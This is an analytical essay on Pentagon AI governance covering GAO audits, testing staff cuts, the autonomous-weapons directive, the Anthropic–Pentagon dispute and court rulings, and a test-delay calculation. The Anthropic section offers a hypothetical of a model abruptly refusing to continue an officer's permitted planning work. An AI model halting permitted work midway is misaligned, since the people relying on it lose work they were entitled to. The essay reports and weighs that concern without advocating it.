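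In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had not clearly defined the role of its central AI office, partly because two founding documents were still drafts. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved that office down a level, so its head now reports to the under secretary for research instead of the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior official. The official reason, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), was to drive the adoption of AI.

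The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. More telling, officials had already told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the AI office was restructuring. The gap began at least partly as a lack of staff, but a shortage that a department knows about and does not plan to end also reflects its priorities. In a January speech, Hegseth called the Pentagon's slow "staffing and committee cycles" unacceptable.

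### Who tests the weapons?

The Pentagon has also cut the staff of the office that checks weapons independently of the armed services that want them. Congress created this office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. It approves test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on how weapons perform in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, saying that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require.

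Hegseth disagrees with people who think the office needs its staff, and he could be right about some of the duplication. Suppose an armed service's own testers miss a serious fault in 20 per cent of new systems. If the independent office caught half of those faults, the share would fall to 10 per cent. If it relied on the same trials and made the same mistakes, it would add nothing. The Pentagon has not published evidence that would show which case is closer to the truth, and it is too early to know whether more faults are reaching soldiers.

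GAO has also found weaknesses in the Pentagon's testing rules. In a December 2025 review, it compared them with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes and keep asking users for feedback. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the Pentagon's rules for buying software contained some of these practices, but its rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. An AI planning tool bought as software might therefore come under better testing rules than a recognition model built into a new missile.

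The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in that review, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy refused to require test plans to include a formal role for users throughout development, because it said its existing policy already told programmes to work with them. The Navy's reason is public, and GAO considered it and stood by its recommendation. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the Navy ignored the advice.

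Lessons from earlier AI purchases may not reach the next buyer either. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, and urged the agencies to collect and apply the lessons from them, which the Pentagon agreed to do. Without a system for sharing lessons, an office that learned how to write a contract giving it access to a supplier's test data might never tell other offices.

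Some answers to GAO's survey of the ten AI projects point to secrecy as an obstacle. A Marine Corps official said that the Pentagon's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, which probably include some of its most sensitive projects. An Air Force official complained that suppliers did not reveal enough about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their models. The Air Force is therefore a little like a foreign inspector who has a copy of the software, although the Air Force can test the version it will use and require disclosure in its next contract.

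In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common method for assessing AI models. This would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to run the tests.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must also review and approve most new types of autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

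The directive also requires realistic testing, and new tests if changes such as further machine learning alter how the weapon operates. This is hard to reconcile with the January strategy's requirement that the latest models reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Both rules can be followed if the 30-day limit applies to office software and planning tools but not to weapons that still need testing. But a commercial model could help to direct a drone, and an official would then have to decide which rule to follow.

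EconoTimes reports that the strategy required the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with it. In 2026 the Pentagon began rewriting the directive. The directive's procedures matter more than its sentence about human judgment, because a new version could keep that sentence and still weaken the policy considerably, for example by exempting more weapons from senior review or letting a lower-ranking official grant waivers. Changing the procedures would not by itself show disregard for expert advice, since some reviews may be slow and find little. The Pentagon could support the case for changing them by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, how long the reviews took and how often they changed a design.

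Congress has mostly asked for information about these decisions and left the Pentagon to make them. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. These provisions let members object, but usually after the decision has been made.

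In a letter of 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that recent events had increased their concern that agencies were putting rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Reed has called for Congress to set clearer limits on military AI. A separate Senate bill deals with incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Such reports could help even a Pentagon that wants to move fast, because an office that had bought a model could learn about a failure at another office before suffering the same one.

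### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is unusual because the warning came from the company selling the product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its model Claude was the first from a leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. Anthropic says that in September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful uses", and that the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

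Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the armed forces, not private companies, make operational decisions. But he argued that the leading AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. That is technical advice from people who know the model well, though the company also had a reputation to protect. The company's limit on surveillance rests mainly on a view about civil liberties, on which engineers have no special authority.

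On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. A few days later Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had traditionally used for companies linked to foreign adversaries. He found that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which reached different results because they applied different laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that one law concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that this did not cover a company enforcing limits on its product in good faith, and that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The second law covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.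 On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

*Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the majority's reasoning. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by its contract, though they had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble.

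The Pentagon's concern has some merit. Suppose an officer is using a model to plan the defence of an airfield, and the model refuses to continue because the plan includes drones that choose their own targets. The officer needs to know about that refusal before the attack begins. But the army could test for such refusals, or require the supplier to list them and announce any change in advance.

The Pentagon's later behaviour also makes the danger look less urgent than Hegseth claimed. It set a late-August deadline for removing Claude, but sources told the BBC that the department was still using the model in late September, including in military operations against Iran. The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, who said the delay showed that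 such tools were "not just plug and play". The delay may therefore be better evidence of how hard it was to remove Claude from the Maven system than of whether officials trusted it.

It is also unclear how much the Pentagon objects to the limits themselves. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those limits sound much like Anthropic's, although the full contracts may differ in important ways. The Pentagon may object less to a restriction written into a contract than to one trained into a model, or it may have lost patience with Anthropic after a public quarrel.

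On the available evidence, the Pentagon heard Anthropic's advice and rejected it. They disagreed less about how reliable Claude was than about who should decide its uses. The January strategy had already settled that question in general terms. GAO notes that it redefined Responsible AI to mean using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. An official who follows the strategy now has a reason to avoid a supplier that says its model is unsuitable for a lawful task. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer to keep such doubts to themselves, though there is no public evidence yet that any have.

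On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive branch since 2018. No decision was public at that point, and the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

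### Doubts in China and Britain

Chinese experts have published doubts about military AI too. For a 2024 CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The writers thought that the PLA faced serious problems collecting good military data, connecting its sensors and networks, and testing its systems. Some doubted that commanders should trust software whose reasoning nobody could explain, and some worried that it might escalate a conflict.

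The PLA nevertheless published thousands of AI-related tenders in 2023 and 2024, many with deadlines of only a few months. Some of these purchases, such as those for data collection, may be attempts to solve the problems the experts described, and a small experiment is a sensible way to test a doubtful idea, so the tenders do not show that the PLA ignored its experts. It would be disregarding their advice if it put a system into service after its own testers reported that it failed, but those reports are secret. The articles are also imperfect evidence of what Chinese officers believe. A researcher who writes that the PLA lacks good data may want a grant to collect it, and censors presumably keep the most damaging criticism out of journals.

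Britain offers a clearer example of open disagreement. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapons. The committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, arguing that Britain would find it hard to make policy on them without one. The government declined because it thought a narrow definition could quickly become outdated and hinder international talks. Both arguments are reasonable, and readers can compare them because the government had to reply in public.

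Expert advice doesn't always favour caution. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee complained of a gap between what the Ministry of Defence said about the importance of AI and what it was doing, and wanted the ministry to develop and adopt AI faster. Taking another three years to buy a first useful system would therefore depart from expert advice, as skipping tests would.

### Does anyone ask how a system will look to a rival?

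A procurement office choosing software to find mobile missile launchers will ask how many launchers the software finds, how often it raises false alarms, what it costs and whether using it would be legal. The office may never ask what a nuclear-armed rival will believe about the software, or what the rival might do in a crisis as a result. Software that works poorly but frightens the rival could make a crisis more dangerous than better software that the rival never hears about.

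None of the American, British or Chinese procurement documents and audits discussed here describes a requirement to assess how a system would affect a crisis. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 focuses on whether a weapon attacks the targets its operators intend. Pentagon programmes must also comply with existing arms control agreements, but none of these limits military AI. Many states review whether new weapons are lawful, but a lawful system can still threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. Classified reviews may cover crisis effects, and senior officials may discuss them informally. The published record is too small and too heavily American to rule out a formal requirement elsewhere.

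For a period beginning in 1975, US law required "arms control impact statements" for nuclear weapons programmes, for other military programmes above a certain cost, and for any others that might significantly affect arms control. When the administration asked Congress to fund one of these programmes, it had to include an analysis of the programme's effect on arms control policy and negotiations.

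Members of Congress complained that the first arms control impact statements were too short and bland to be useful, but some later ones were frank. A statement on the MX, a large and accurate American missile, warned that Soviet leaders who feared for their own missiles might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The United States built the MX anyway, and Congress dropped the requirement for the statements in the 1990s.

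A similar statement for military AI could set out what a rival is likely to learn about the system, the worst the rival might reasonably assume, and how that assumption could change its behaviour in a crisis. It would not need to explain how the software works. For the launcher-finding software, the statement might conclude that the rival would assume it works and would keep its missiles ready to fire within minutes. The buyer could then keep the software secret, limit where the armed forces use it, or buy it with a clearer idea of the danger. For a patrol boat with simple rules for avoiding collisions, the statement would need only a paragraph.

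An assessment of how rivals might react to a new system in a crisis would have weaknesses. The office that wants the system would have a reason to play down the danger, so someone else should write or at least review the assessment. Analysts often misjudge how foreign leaders think, and some buyers might regard a rival's fear as an advantage. But an assessment would at least make those buyers say so to the officials who would have to manage the crisis. It would also cost very little compared with the system, so a shortage of staff is unlikely to explain why such assessments appear to be missing. It seems more likely that procurement offices regard crises as the business of diplomats, while diplomats rarely see the requirements for new software.

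### When is it worth waiting for a test?

Defenders of faster procurement can reply that waiting for advice to be followed also does harm, and the record supports them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, puts the average time for a major American weapons programme to deliver at about 12 years. Software that took that long would be useless by the time it arrived, and soldiers have to keep fighting with the old system while they wait for a better one.

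Whether a test is worth the wait depends on how long the software will stay useful and how quickly its users would notice a fault. Suppose a drone hits its target 40 per cent of the time with its current software. A new version would raise this to 50 per cent if sound, but has a one-in-five chance of a fault that would cut it to 10 per cent. The army expects to replace the new version after 30 days.

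If the army installs it at once and never notices a fault, the average hit rate will be 42 per cent. If it first runs a test that always finds the fault, it will have 40 per cent during the test and an average of 48 per cent afterwards, because it will go back to the old version if the new one is faulty. With a test that takes up a fraction f of the 30 days, waiting is better when

40f + 48(1 − f) > 42

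which means when f is below 0.75, so a test of up to about 22 days is worthwhile.

If the drone crews noticed the fault within two days and switched back to the old software, installing the new version at once would give an average of 47.6 per cent. A test would then be worth the delay only if it took less than a day and a half. Ukrainian drone units are in roughly this position, so fielding new software quickly can be the best way for them to test it.

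A headquarters that uses software to recommend targets is closer to the first case, because it often cannot see its mistakes. The calculation does not work for a nuclear warning system, because it assumes that a fault leads to a few missed targets and that the army can go back to the old version. A false warning in a crisis might not give either side a chance to try again.

Speed and testing also conflict less than the argument suggests. The companies in GAO's 2025 review test early and often because this helps them deliver sooner. A fault costs less to fix in a design than in a finished product. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that the Pentagon should treat responsible AI and operationally effective AI as the same thing. Filling the seven empty posts in the Responsible AI Division would add little to the budget of a department that requested about $54 billion for autonomous warfare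 in a single year.
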